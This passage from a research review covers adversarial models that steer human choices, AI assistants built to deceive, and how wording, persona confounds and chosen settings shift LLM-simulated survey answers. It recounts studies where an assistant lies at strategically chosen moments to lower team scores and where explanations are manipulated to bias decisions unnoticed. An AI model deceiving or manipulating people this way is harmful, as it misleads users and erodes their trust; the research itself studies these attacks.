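In each of the third game's ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units of money and can hand over any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and passes it to a trustee, who can return any part of it. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. To fit the network, the team first had 232 people play with a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment, so a trustee trying to make a profit has to return some money to attract larger investments.

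The team trained two adversaries for this game. The profit-seeking one, which played against 209 people, earned points for the money it kept. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round, when there were no future investments to protect. If someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them to invest more.

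The fairness-seeking adversary played with 155 people and earned points for finishing the game with equal totals. When someone invested 10 units, it returned about 30%. At that point the investor has kept 10 units and the trustee holds 30, so returning a third would leave both with 20. No repayment can make the round equal if the investment is below 5 units. For example, someone who invests 4 keeps 16, and the trustee has only 12 even if it returns nothing. This adversary therefore also repaid generously at the start, to raise investments enough that it could balance the totals.

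Both adversaries achieved their goals, although each did slightly worse with people than with the network. The profit-seeking one earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fairness-seeking one, and the fairness-seeking one left a significantly smaller earnings gap between the players than either of the others. However, the profits are weak evidence of steering, because a trustee that repays less keeps more of every investment even if it has no influence on how much people invest. The investments are better evidence, and they rose over the rounds when people played with the fairness-seeking adversary.

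### An adversary trained on the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues swapped the two adversaries from the two-square game to see how much the tactics depend on the learner. The figures are the percentages of trials on which the network picked the target.

| | Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Adversary trained on people's choices | 55.2% | 76.4% |

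After the swap, neither adversary did much better than an even split. A Q-learner acts only on its two values, whereas people have habits, such as alternating between the squares, that depend on more than the rewards each square has given so far. A tactic that exploits such a habit will have little effect on a learner without it. The weak results after the swap make the 70% more convincing as evidence that the fitted network resembles people. If almost any adversary could steer almost any learner, an adversary could succeed with people even if the network did not resemble them. But the 58.1% was measured on a network, and the team did not run the Q-learning adversary on people.

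A network fitted to people can also be wrong about them in situations its training data did not cover. Suppose no player in the records ever got ten smileys in a row. The network will still produce a probability after such a run, but nothing in the data constrains it. If that probability is far too high, the adversary will earn many points for producing these runs and will learn to produce more of them. The resulting attack works very well against the network but may have no effect on people.

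This problem is called extrapolation error, and Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit it. When the steering fails, they suggest adding the new players' choices to the data, refitting the network, training another adversary and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge, but each round needs a new group of people. Extrapolation is likely to be a bigger problem for persuasive messages, because there are only four ways to place smileys on a trial but an enormous number of ways to write an argument.

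### Choice engineering

The game with two squares comes from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). Choice architects use psychological rules of thumb to influence what people pick, for example by putting fruit at eye level. Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether using quantitative models of choice, which they call choice engineering, could influence people more effectively. Over 100 trials, entrants had to make players favour one of the two options, with exactly 25 rewards on each. They could fix the rewards in advance or write a program that reacted to the player.

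The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their program scored highest and used no fitted model. They started from the idea that people like regularity and will stay with an option to find out how a pattern continues. As long as a player keeps choosing the target, rewards arrive at regular intervals that slowly lengthen, from every trial to every fourth trial. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops until the player has settled on the target again. The program assigns the other option's rewards to trials when the player seems most committed to the target, and saves any that remain for the final trials.

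The 262 people who played against this program, in two nearly identical versions, chose the target 69.8% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got 70% under the same budget. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but the trained adversary doesn't seem much stronger than what a pair of researchers could devise by hand. Its main advantage is that the same procedure works on other games without anyone needing a theory of them.

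It is less clear why the hand-written program worked. Its designers take the result as support for the idea that people value regularity in itself. But players also found far more rewards on the regular side, partly because they looked there more often, so ordinary learning from reward could explain at least some of the preference. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of the competition, leaves separating these explanations to future work.

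According to the same account, the team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule. Reacting to the player therefore seems to have added about six percentage points, although the team's two designs also differed in other ways.

A quantitative model also succeeded in the competition. Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several behavioural tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition. This appears to contradict Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, whose intuition-based entry beat all others, but Technion UK is probably describing only the fixed schedules, not the programs that reacted to players. If so, the Q-learning result fits well with the result for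 the swapped adversaries. An attack on a model transfers to people only if the model resembles them in the relevant ways, and Q-learning is too simple for that.

The steering cost players a little money. Among players who faced the hand-written program, those who divided their choices fairly evenly (between 40% and 60% on the target) collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6. Random clicking would collect 25 on average. Each reward was worth one cent, so the difference between the two groups was about three and a half cents.

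### Misleading people through an AI assistant

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin used a learned model of people to attack judgements that look more like everyday ones. In one task, participants read seven facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and decided whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI system gave its own prediction and an explanation listing how much each fact had contributed. Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 78 people, then used it to find explanations that would push people to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women earned less, whatever the AI system had predicted.

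Each decision stands alone in this task, so the attack doesn't need reinforcement learning. It starts from random numbers $e'$ in the explanation and repeatedly changes them in whichever direction makes the desired decision more likely:

$$e' \leftarrow e' - \eta\,\nabla_{e'}\big(L_{\text{behaviour}}+\lambda L_{\text{consistency}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of each change, $L_{\text{behaviour}}$ is how far the network's predicted decision is from the one the attacker wants, $L_{\text{consistency}}$ is a penalty for explanations that no longer support the AI system's own prediction, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty. The penalty helps limit how much the explanation changes, because an explanation that contradicted the system's advice would look suspicious.

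New participants then saw the same AI predictions with either these explanations or standard ones. The manipulated explanations made decisions significantly less fair between groups, and people generally noticed nothing wrong with them. Li and Yin ran the same kind of attack on judgements about reoffending, biased text and toxic text. Across the four tasks, their models of people correctly predicted only 65% to 79% of individual decisions. An attacker may therefore not need a very accurate model, since an attack only has to push decisions in the right direction often enough to shift the overall result.

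People stop listening to an assistant that repeatedly gives bad advice. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) designed an attack around this problem in *Learning to Lie*. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and then each divided influence points among the three of them and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75% of the time. In the last 15, it could lie to lower the score.

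The program behind the assistant chose when to lie by predicting how the students would hand out their points. Musaffar and colleagues compared two models for making this prediction. One comes from psychology and treats trust as a quantity that depends on the number of right answers so far, $n_s$, and wrong ones, $n_f$:

$$\text{average trust}=\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ reflect how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 0.75, and one more wrong answer lowers it to 0.69. The full version also scales the figures so that each student's trust in the four members adds up to 1. The other model is a small neural network fitted to the points students had given in earlier games. It uses only the last five rounds as a record of past performance.

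When the assistant lied, it backed the student who had been right most often so far, if that student was wrong this time. A team is likely to believe an answer that both its best student and its assistant support.

The 13 teams that faced the neural-network attack scored significantly lower than they had in the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the psychology-based attack also scored lower on average, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This matches the result from the two-square game, where the adversary also needed a model fitted closely to people. However, in the final published version, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) described the psychology-based model as not far behind the neural network at predicting trust.

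It is hard to say how much of the damage came from clever timing. Extra wrong answers at random times will also hurt a team that listens to the assistant, and the 2025 version has no comparison teams whose assistant gave wrong answers at random. The students gave the assistant's answers fewer points as the wrong answers added up, but too late to avoid the damage.

Musaffar and colleagues also replayed the games to four language models. Each model received the students' chat, everyone's answers and the record of who had been right, and divided up the points itself. The instructions included a warning, which the students never got, that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. All four models still scored significantly lower once the lying began. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, largely because they had done best before the attack. The same lies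 harmed both people and language models, but this isn't quite a test of simulated people, because the models were told to score as highly as possible and could do that without distributing trust as a student would.

### Predicting who will move

Some players are easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues try to predict which ones, using recurrent networks with only four units. Networks that small are easier to inspect because a researcher can map how the internal state changes after each kind of event. If the same event keeps happening, the state may settle at a fixed point, where it stops changing.

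In a task with two options, the fixed point for unrewarded choices is the preference a player would eventually settle into if they kept choosing the same option and never got a reward. George and colleagues report that this fixed point moved from −0.24 in normal play to +1.11 under an adversary's rewards. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing the same option again, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%, so the steered player would usually go back to an option that kept giving them nothing. They conclude that adversaries change the whole pattern of how people respond to reward, rather than steering them one trial at a time.

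The evidence for that is indirect, because a fixed point describes what the fitted network would do after an endless run of the same event, which no player ever experiences. In a go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go signals moved from −2.81 to +1.32. If positive values mean pressing the key, someone who kept seeing no-go signals would end up pressing on most of them. Yet in Dezfouli and colleagues' version, players facing the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors in a game with 35 no-go signals, so they correctly held back on about two thirds or more of them. The fixed points may well be another case of extrapolation error.

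George and colleagues claim that they can tell how susceptible someone is before an attack begins. A player's fixed point in normal play correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, and the 36% of players who resisted had started out almost indifferent between the options. They propose that auditors fit a small network to each user's log and look for fixed points outside the normal range, which would suggest that a company is using rewards to steer people. An attacker could use the same measurement to choose whom to target.

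The correlation may be partly an artefact. George and colleagues give the slope as −0.86 logits per logit, which suggests that they measured susceptibility as a change in the same quantity they used to predict it. If a player's first measurement is too low by chance, the later change will look too big, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. If the measurements were pure noise, the slope would be −1. A cleaner test would use one session of normal play to predict susceptibility and a separate session as the baseline for measuring the change.

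## Changes of wording and instruction that shift survey answers

In the computer games, an adversary had to change what people earned or what an assistant told them. Much smaller changes can shift a simulated person's survey answers, such as moving "agree" to the end of the list of options or adding a sentence to the start of the prompt.

Real respondents also react to wording and layout, so we again need to know how much people's answers would have changed. Some studies test the same change on both people and models. Others change only the model's prompt, so older research on human surveys has to serve as a rough baseline.

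### Order, labels and format

The probability that a language model gives to an answer depends on the whole prompt, including the answer's place in the list and the letter or number in front of it. Suppose a baker asks a simulated customer whether she would buy rye bread, and the model adds a bonus to the score of whichever option comes last. At a temperature of 1,

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+b)}}$$

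where $c$ is the lead in score that "yes" owes to the persona and the question, and $b$ is the effect of its position. If $c$ is 1 and position has no effect, the customer says yes 73% of the time. With a bonus of 1 for the last option, she says yes 88% of the time when "yes" comes last ($b=1$) and 50% of the time when it comes first ($b=-1$).

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, looked for such effects in nine language models. They took 62 questions from the World Values Survey and put each one to each model 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of 11 altered forms, which came to 167,400 interviews. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The bias was extreme in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*,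 report that it chose the same option more than 20 times as often once that option moved to the end. (For that to be possible, the model must have chosen it less than 5% of the time when it came first.)

Those models answered without a persona, but adding one doesn't seem to reduce such shifts much. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested models that answered as members of demographic groups, and reversing the order of the answer options moved their average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. The shift went in the same direction for every group, whether the personas were in the prompt or the model was fine-tuned to represent the groups, so it probably comes from the base model.

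*Beyond Marginal Distributions* describes order effects in human surveys as generally modest. According to Rupprecht and colleagues, people who read a list of options tend to favour the early ones, while people who hear it tend to favour the late ones. The models behaved more like listeners, even though their prompts were written. Neither team gave its altered questions to people, so we can't calculate how much more the models' answers shifted than people's would have, but the difference is probably large for the less stable models.

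The labels on answers can also affect which one a model chooses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and found biases such as a tendency to choose the answer labelled "A". When they randomised the order to cancel these biases, the answers came close to random choice, regardless of model size. Random answers can look accurate for a group whose opinions are evenly split. If half of a town's pensioners and 90% of its students want a new bus route, a model that answers yes or no at random will seem to represent the pensioners well but not the students.

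Researchers now often ask each question twice, reversing the order of the answer options the second time, as *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) does in a comparison of models with people. Averaging the two answers cancels a bias towards one end of the list. However, if a simulated customer always picks the last option when asked how much they like rye bread, the average will make them appear undecided, even though the model's answers did not depend on the question.

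Removing "don't know" from the options can change a result even if the model's scores stay the same. Suppose a simulated patient says "yes" with a probability of 30%, "no" with 20% and "don't know" with 50%. Without "don't know", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" become 60% and 40%, so support doubles. People who can't say "don't know" move towards the middle of the scale, which survey researchers call opinion floating. Both people and models also tend to choose a middle option if there is one. Kreutner and colleagues report that 67% of the models chose the middle significantly more often when a five-point scale included it, and 89% did so on an 11-point scale.

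Kreutner and colleagues also list the percentage of questions on which each model's spread of answers stayed exactly the same after a change. The table gives this percentage for four of the models.

| Change | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options in reverse order | 0% | 8% | 50% | 69% |
| No "don't know" | 11% | 39% | 73% | 76% |
| Middle option added or removed | 3% | 27% | 60% | 55% |
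| Typo from a neighbouring key | 0% | 23% | 58% | 66% |
| Question paraphrased | 2% | 16% | 66% | 55% |

This measure is strict, because it counts one different answer in 25 as a change, and it doesn't show how far the answers moved. The two larger models were much steadier, but each of these edits still changed their answers on a quarter to a half of the questions. A typo would hardly affect a human reader's answers, so almost any change it causes in a model's answers is too much. All of these models are old, and newer ones may well be steadier.

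Rupprecht and colleagues also combined a paraphrase with reversed options. In eight of the nine models, this changed more answers than any single edit did. An attacker could therefore combine edits that each look harmless. Pressuring the model, by telling it that the research was very important and that it had better not refuse, affected the answers less than reversing the options did.

Asking questions all at once instead of separately can also change the answers. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models answer 16 questions as each of 7,530 American survey respondents, rating how warmly they felt towards various social groups from 0 to 100. Putting all 16 questions in one prompt, instead of asking each in a new conversation, reduced the gap between the spread of simulated answers and the spread of human answers by about 8% for Llama-3.3-70B and about a third for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.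 The larger model's average error for individuals hardly changed, at 17.7 points with one prompt and 17.9 with separate conversations.

Sometimes a wording that pushes people one way pushes models the other way. People tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, a habit known as acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on 37,975 variations of questions, cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in people. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models leaned towards "No" in English. The models were classifying legal texts, so the result may not apply to opinions. If it does, starting a question with "do you agree" would raise support among people and lower it among simulated people.

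*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also describes an earlier test of nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. In that test, training on human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, made models less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to changes that don't.

### Changes of meaning that models miss

A model can also give the same answer when people would change theirs. Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's, across 464 descriptions of moral and immoral acts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model did well because its training data contained a lot of similar text. They rewrote such descriptions to change the meaning while keeping most of the words.

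They chose 30 of the descriptions and wrote a second version of each. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The instructions for both people and models said that any surprising words were not errors.

| What Person X did | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
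|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → +1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner → its key | +3.36 → −0.47 | +3.64 → +3.74 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

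On the original descriptions, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded versions, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64, and the models' ratings changed too little. Ignoring direction, a rewording changed people's average rating by 2.20 points, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25.

Centaur did only slightly better than the Llama model it is built on, even though it was fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The evidence against these two models is weaker than against the GPT models. Ratings of the old and new versions correlated at 0.83 for Centaur and 0.80 for Llama, compared with 0.54 for people, but neither model's difference from people was significant after correction for multiple tests. Both models did differ from people in a second test, of whether a single line could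 describe how old ratings relate to new ones for people and model together.

Schröder and colleagues attribute the result to language models generalising to text with similar words, whereas people respond to meaning. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o-mini's rating of the traps moved by more than two points when "rats" replaced "cats". The researchers also wrote the new versions to keep the wording similar while changing the meaning, and an ordinary questionnaire contains few items like these. A current model might easily tell "shaming" from "shaving", but only a comparison with people would show whether its ratings move by the right amount.

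A simulated person can react too much to the form of a question and too little to its content, and an attacker can exploit either fault. To exploit the second, a campaign could change the key word in a question that has a popular answer. GPT-4o-mini would then highly rate the release of rightfully convicted prisoners, while real respondents would object.

Both faults also appeared in one task from the Columbia project. Peng and colleagues asked 300 people and their digital twins how likely they were to share news articles, on a scale from 1 to 7. Changing the headline shifted the rating by up to 1.90 points for the average person and 1.18 for the average twin. Changing the number of likes shifted it by 0.39 for people and 0.99 for twins. Over 99% of the twins preferred articles with 2,000 likes to articles with 20, whereas people split about evenly. Inflating an article's like count would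 therefore make twins rate it as much more shareable, with very little effect on whether people share it.

### Obedient twins

Developers train language models to follow instructions, so Peng and colleagues tested whether twins would follow a survey's instructions more readily than people do. Their sub-study, "Obedient Twins", included 1,001 people and their twins.

In the first task, people and twins rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100. They then considered the opposite view, wrote one argument for it that they found compelling, and rated their support again. They were given no arguments, so any persuasion came from their own thinking.

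In the second task, people and their twins imagined three situations and rated how they would feel on scales from 1 to 7. Each situation had two versions, and each person and their twin saw the same version. For example, some imagined solving a puzzle, while others imagined solving a difficult one under time pressure with people watching. The third task used absurd scenarios, such as being an echo, to test whether twins would take seriously an instruction that made no sense to people.

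| Task | People's shift | Twins' shift | Who moved more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the other side (0 to 100) | 6.17 | 2.80 | People |
| Working in a team, with or without a late colleague | 0.48 | 0.14 | People |
| Solving a puzzle, with or without pressure | 1.22 | 0.63 | People |
| Lying in bed with a headache or a sharp pain in the foot | 0.12 | 0.57 | Twins |
| Being an echo that comes before or during its sound | 0.13 | 0.15 | Similar size, opposite directions |
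| Hearing smells or smelling sounds | 0.26 | 0.19 | Similar size, opposite directions |
| Being a mirror without light or one that shows the past | 0.88 | 0.56 | People |

The twins were not especially obedient. They moved clearly more than people in only one case, the pain in the foot. The two similar results from the absurd scenarios are not successes either. Peng and colleagues had no expectation about direction there, so they compared only the sizes of the shifts. But if people feel 0.26 points more powerful after one instruction and twins feel 0.19 points less powerful, the excess response is −0.45. (For the echo, neither shift was statistically significant.)

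The basic income result needs some caution because people and twins got slightly different instructions. People were told whether to argue for or against a basic income, while twins were told only to take a different position from their own. The study also had no comparison group that rated its support twice without considering the other side. Someone who starts near the end of the scale has more room to move towards the middle, which the study counts as moving to the other side, so some of the 6.17 points may be ordinary inconsistency between the two ratings.

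People's shifts also varied far more than the twins', with a standard deviation of 14.80 points compared with 2.43, so a typical twin made a small shift similar to the other twins'. People with extreme views changed slightly less than other people, as we might expect if they felt more certain, whereas twins with extreme views changed slightly more than other twins.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that GPT-4 overreacts to messages and instructions. The studies used different models, personas and tasks, and there may be no general rule about whether simulated people change their answers too much or too little.

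### One persona, two people

An extra sentence can also change which person the model is playing. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that many experiments on simulated people confuse this with the same person changing their mind.

A pollster can measure the effect of a leading statement by showing it to a random half of a sample. The two halves contain similar people, so the statement is the only systematic difference between them. With simulated people, a researcher gives the model the same persona twice, say a 50-year-old woman, and adds a different statement each time. The two simulated women may differ in other ways too, because the persona leaves out party, religion and nearly everything else, and the model fills these gaps using the whole prompt, including the statement. For example, in the text the model learned from, people who hear a lot about border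 security probably differ from people who hear a lot about what immigrants contribute.

If $s$ is the statement and $x$ stands for the traits that the persona leaves out, the two experiments measure

$$\text{real people: } \sum_x P(\text{answer}\mid s,x)\,P(x) \qquad\quad \text{simulated people: } \sum_x P(\text{answer}\mid s,x)\,P(x\mid s)$$

Only the last factor differs. A simulated person's unstated traits can depend on which statement is shown, unlike a real person's traits.

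In this invented example, the question is whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority, and party is the only missing trait.

| | After the "low priority" statement | After the "high priority" statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who answer "high" | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Democrats who answer "high" | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Real sample, half Republican both times | 55% | 59% | 4 points |
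| Simulated sample, 30% Republican, then 70% | 45% | 69% | 24 points |

Both statements have a true effect of 4 points in both parties. The simulation shows 24 points because the model plays a Republican more often after the second statement, so the other 20 points come from comparing groups with different party mixes.

The error can also hide a real effect. Doctors mostly send reminder letters to patients who forget their tablets. A model that has learned this pattern may play a more forgetful patient when its prompt includes a reminder, which would make the letters look useless even if they help every patient who gets one.

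Lin and colleagues looked for this problem using questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Their personas consisted of only an age and a sex. Before the question about illegal immigration, they put one of two leading statements in the prompt. The first was that border security is a top concern for many people because of national security, strain on public resources and the rule of law. The second was about immigrants' contribution to the economy, with a suggestion that enforcement should matter less than reform. For five models, they ran 100 personas 30 times with each statement, and they did a smaller run with Gemini 3 Flash.

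To find out whether the person had changed, they used negative controls, which are questions whose answers the statement should not affect. Reading about border security doesn't change anyone's race, so if a persona is white more often after one statement than after the other, the model is playing different people. The team also asked about citizenship, party, ideology and five other policy priorities. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another, and measured the gap between the two sets of answers as

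$$\text{distance}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z\big|P(z\mid s_1)-P(z\mid s_2)\big|$$

where $z$ runs over the possible answers. In the example above, the distance for party is 0.4.

Lin and colleagues found substantial distances across the models, with the largest in Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model. They acknowledge that a distance above zero doesn't prove there is a problem. Two sets of 30 answers from the same evenly divided persona would differ by about 0.10 on average by chance.

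Better evidence comes from their attempt to correct the problem. They asked the simulated people for more details about themselves. For each persona, they picked the replies from one of the two conditions at random, added them to the persona and reran the experiment. On the immigration question, the distance fell as they repeated this. The measured effect of the statements changed for the first few rounds, then levelled off. If the model had been playing the same people all along, adding details should have made little difference.

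Adding region, income, education and marital status to the personas at first increased the distance in several models. Adding religion tended to reduce it, as did details closely related to the topic, such as whether the person worked in an industry that often employs immigrants. This is a problem for pollsters, whose personas often consist mainly of general demographics.

The team also simulated people who discussed a book or film with an AI assistant that praised or criticized it. The correction worked for many of the models in these conversations, but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. In the film test, the two models that Lin and colleagues expected to be weakest at inference showed very little change of person. They suggest that models better at guessing missing details may be more prone to the problem. However, one of the two, Gemma-3-4B, had the largest distance in the survey test, so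 the evidence is mixed.

The study didn't show the two statements to real people, so we don't know how large the effect should have been, and an estimate that levels off can still be wrong. Some negative controls are also weaker than others. A statement about immigration can't change someone's race, but it might slightly change how a real person describes their ideology or ranks other priorities.

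An attacker can easily shift a simulated answer with a sentence that changes what kind of person the model infers it is simulating. This attack won't transfer to real people, because reading the sentence doesn't change their traits. A fuller persona should offer some protection because it leaves the model less to infer, which may be one reason the Columbia twins did not overreact to instructions.

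### Choosing the settings that give the wanted result

Whoever runs a simulation must choose a model, a temperature, a persona and a prompt format. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices affect the findings.

The first study used 85 people's answers to two questionnaires. One measures the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compares gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. In the human data, the two scores correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, combining nine models with various temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of grouping the questions. The correlations in the simulated data ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

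Changing one setting could change the conclusion. When GPT-3.5 was given detailed demographics and one question per prompt, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

A researcher who wants to report a strong positive link, a negative link or no link at all can therefore run every combination of settings and publish the one that shows it. The model is unchanged, the data are its real output, and each setting is defensible on its own. This is an input attack with black-box access, limited to settings that a reviewer would accept, and it takes no skill. If each of 20 settings had an independent 10% chance of producing the wanted result, trying them all would succeed 88% of the time. Real settings aren't independent, but a researcher can try far more than 20. Someone who adjusts the prompt in good faith until the results look sensible may end up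 selecting a result in the same way.

Some of the disagreement with the human result comes from the small sample of 85 people. Cummins repeatedly split the sample in half and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The typical error was 0.24, and the simulated samples did about as well, with an error of 0.26. Chance variation in the models' replies is less likely to explain the spread between settings, because the settings with a temperature of 0 covered the whole range, from −0.40 to 0.78.

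The second study reran Argyle and colleagues' 2023 test of how well simulated answers reproduce the connections among 11 items in an American election survey, such as party, ideology and vote. Their simulated sample matched the human pattern with a correlation of 0.72. Cummins tried 66 settings on 500 of the survey's respondents. Some models refused to guess a person's race, gender or age, but 53 settings gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Researchers using the same survey could therefore report that the method works well or that it barely works, depending on the settings they chose.

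Cummins advises researchers to register their settings and measure of success in advance, and to publish the results from all reasonable settings. Where they have human data, they can choose the best setting on one half and test it on the other, or correct the simulated results statistically. In the second study, the setting that did best on one half of the respondents scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other. In the first study, which had only 85 people, the chosen setting missed the human correlation by 0.003 on the first half and by 0.38 on the second. Copying a setting that worked in another study is no safer, since GPT-3.5 with full personal information at a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study but beat only about a quarter of the other settings in the first.

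## Whether arguments move simulated people as they move real ones

An argument gives people a reason to change their minds, which reversing the options on a questionnaire does not. A faithful simulated person should therefore respond to arguments, but it is hard to know how strongly. Three studies from 2026 compared how models and people respond to arguments. All three found large differences, though not always in the same direction.

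### Three comments from Reddit

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. Some participants got two comments in favour and one against, others got the reverse, and others got three fairly neutral ones. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income."

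The team then simulated each participant with six language models. They gave each model the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic, opening opinion and the comments the person had read, and asked it for the person's closing opinion. This produced 1,173 pairs of answers for each model.

| Model | Average of (person − model) | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
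| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.82 |

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the first column, so it measures bias. If a model has no bias, swapping the labels "person" and "model" within a pair should make no systematic difference. The team swapped the labels at random many times to see how large an average difference chance alone would produce. After a correction for six tests, only Llama-3.3-70B had a significant bias, though GPT-5.2 came close (p = 0.017, against a threshold of 0.0083).

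The other five models did not match people either. GPT-5 Mini had almost no bias, but its answers were off by an average of 0.82 points on a scale four points long. The test is also poor at detecting models that overreact to comments. People were randomly assigned to read mostly favourable or mostly hostile comments, so if a model moved everyone twice as far towards the comments as real people went, its errors would largely cancel. When Pohl and colleagues split the data by topic and by set of comments, they found differences that the overall average had hidden. The overall spread of closing opinions also differed significantly from the human one for all six models, most of which gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones.

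The models changed opinions more often than people did, but usually by a single point. People more often kept their opening opinion, and moved further when they did change. Similar averages can hide this difference, as in the earlier example of the patients. If two customers in ten move by two points after an argument for sourdough, the average change is 0.4, and if five of their simulated versions move by one point, it is 0.5. (Some of the large human changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study had no comparison group to measure.)

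Pohl and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may change an answer simply because the prompt mentions that they can. They cite similar results from other studies. Cui and colleagues reran psychology experiments with a model and consistently found larger effects than in people. Rieger and Roesler found that simulated people moved towards advice far more readily than real people and rarely kept their first judgement.

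The same model's simulated people can also change their opinions too much or too little, depending on the wording of the statement. Real people's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points among those who rated the positive statement and by 0.36 among those who rated the negated one. With Gemini 3 Flash, simulated people's support fell by 0.54 points (0.11 too much) and 0.05 points (0.31 too little), although they started from the same opinions as the real people.

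### Which comment convinced whom

To compare rankings of the three comments, the team used Kendall's rank correlation. Three comments make three pairs, and

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{3}$$

A score of 1 means the person and the model ranked the comments identically, and −1 means they ranked them in reverse order. The six models' average scores ranged from −0.036 to 0.020, about what random ranking would give.

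Real people disagreed a lot about the comments, so nobody should expect a score near 1. But each model's simulated people tended to prefer the same comments. If most real people had also preferred those comments, the average scores would have been somewhat above zero.

By contrast, Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects of messages. Their messages covered many subjects, and some were much stronger than others. Pohl and colleagues used only comments that were good enough to change someone's mind, and asked for each individual's ranking of them. They also measured how convincing people said a comment was, which may differ from how much it moved them. A campaign choosing among several decent arguments on a fixed topic faces a problem closer to the one Pohl and colleagues studied, where simulated people were no help.

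### Opening opinions and simulation drift

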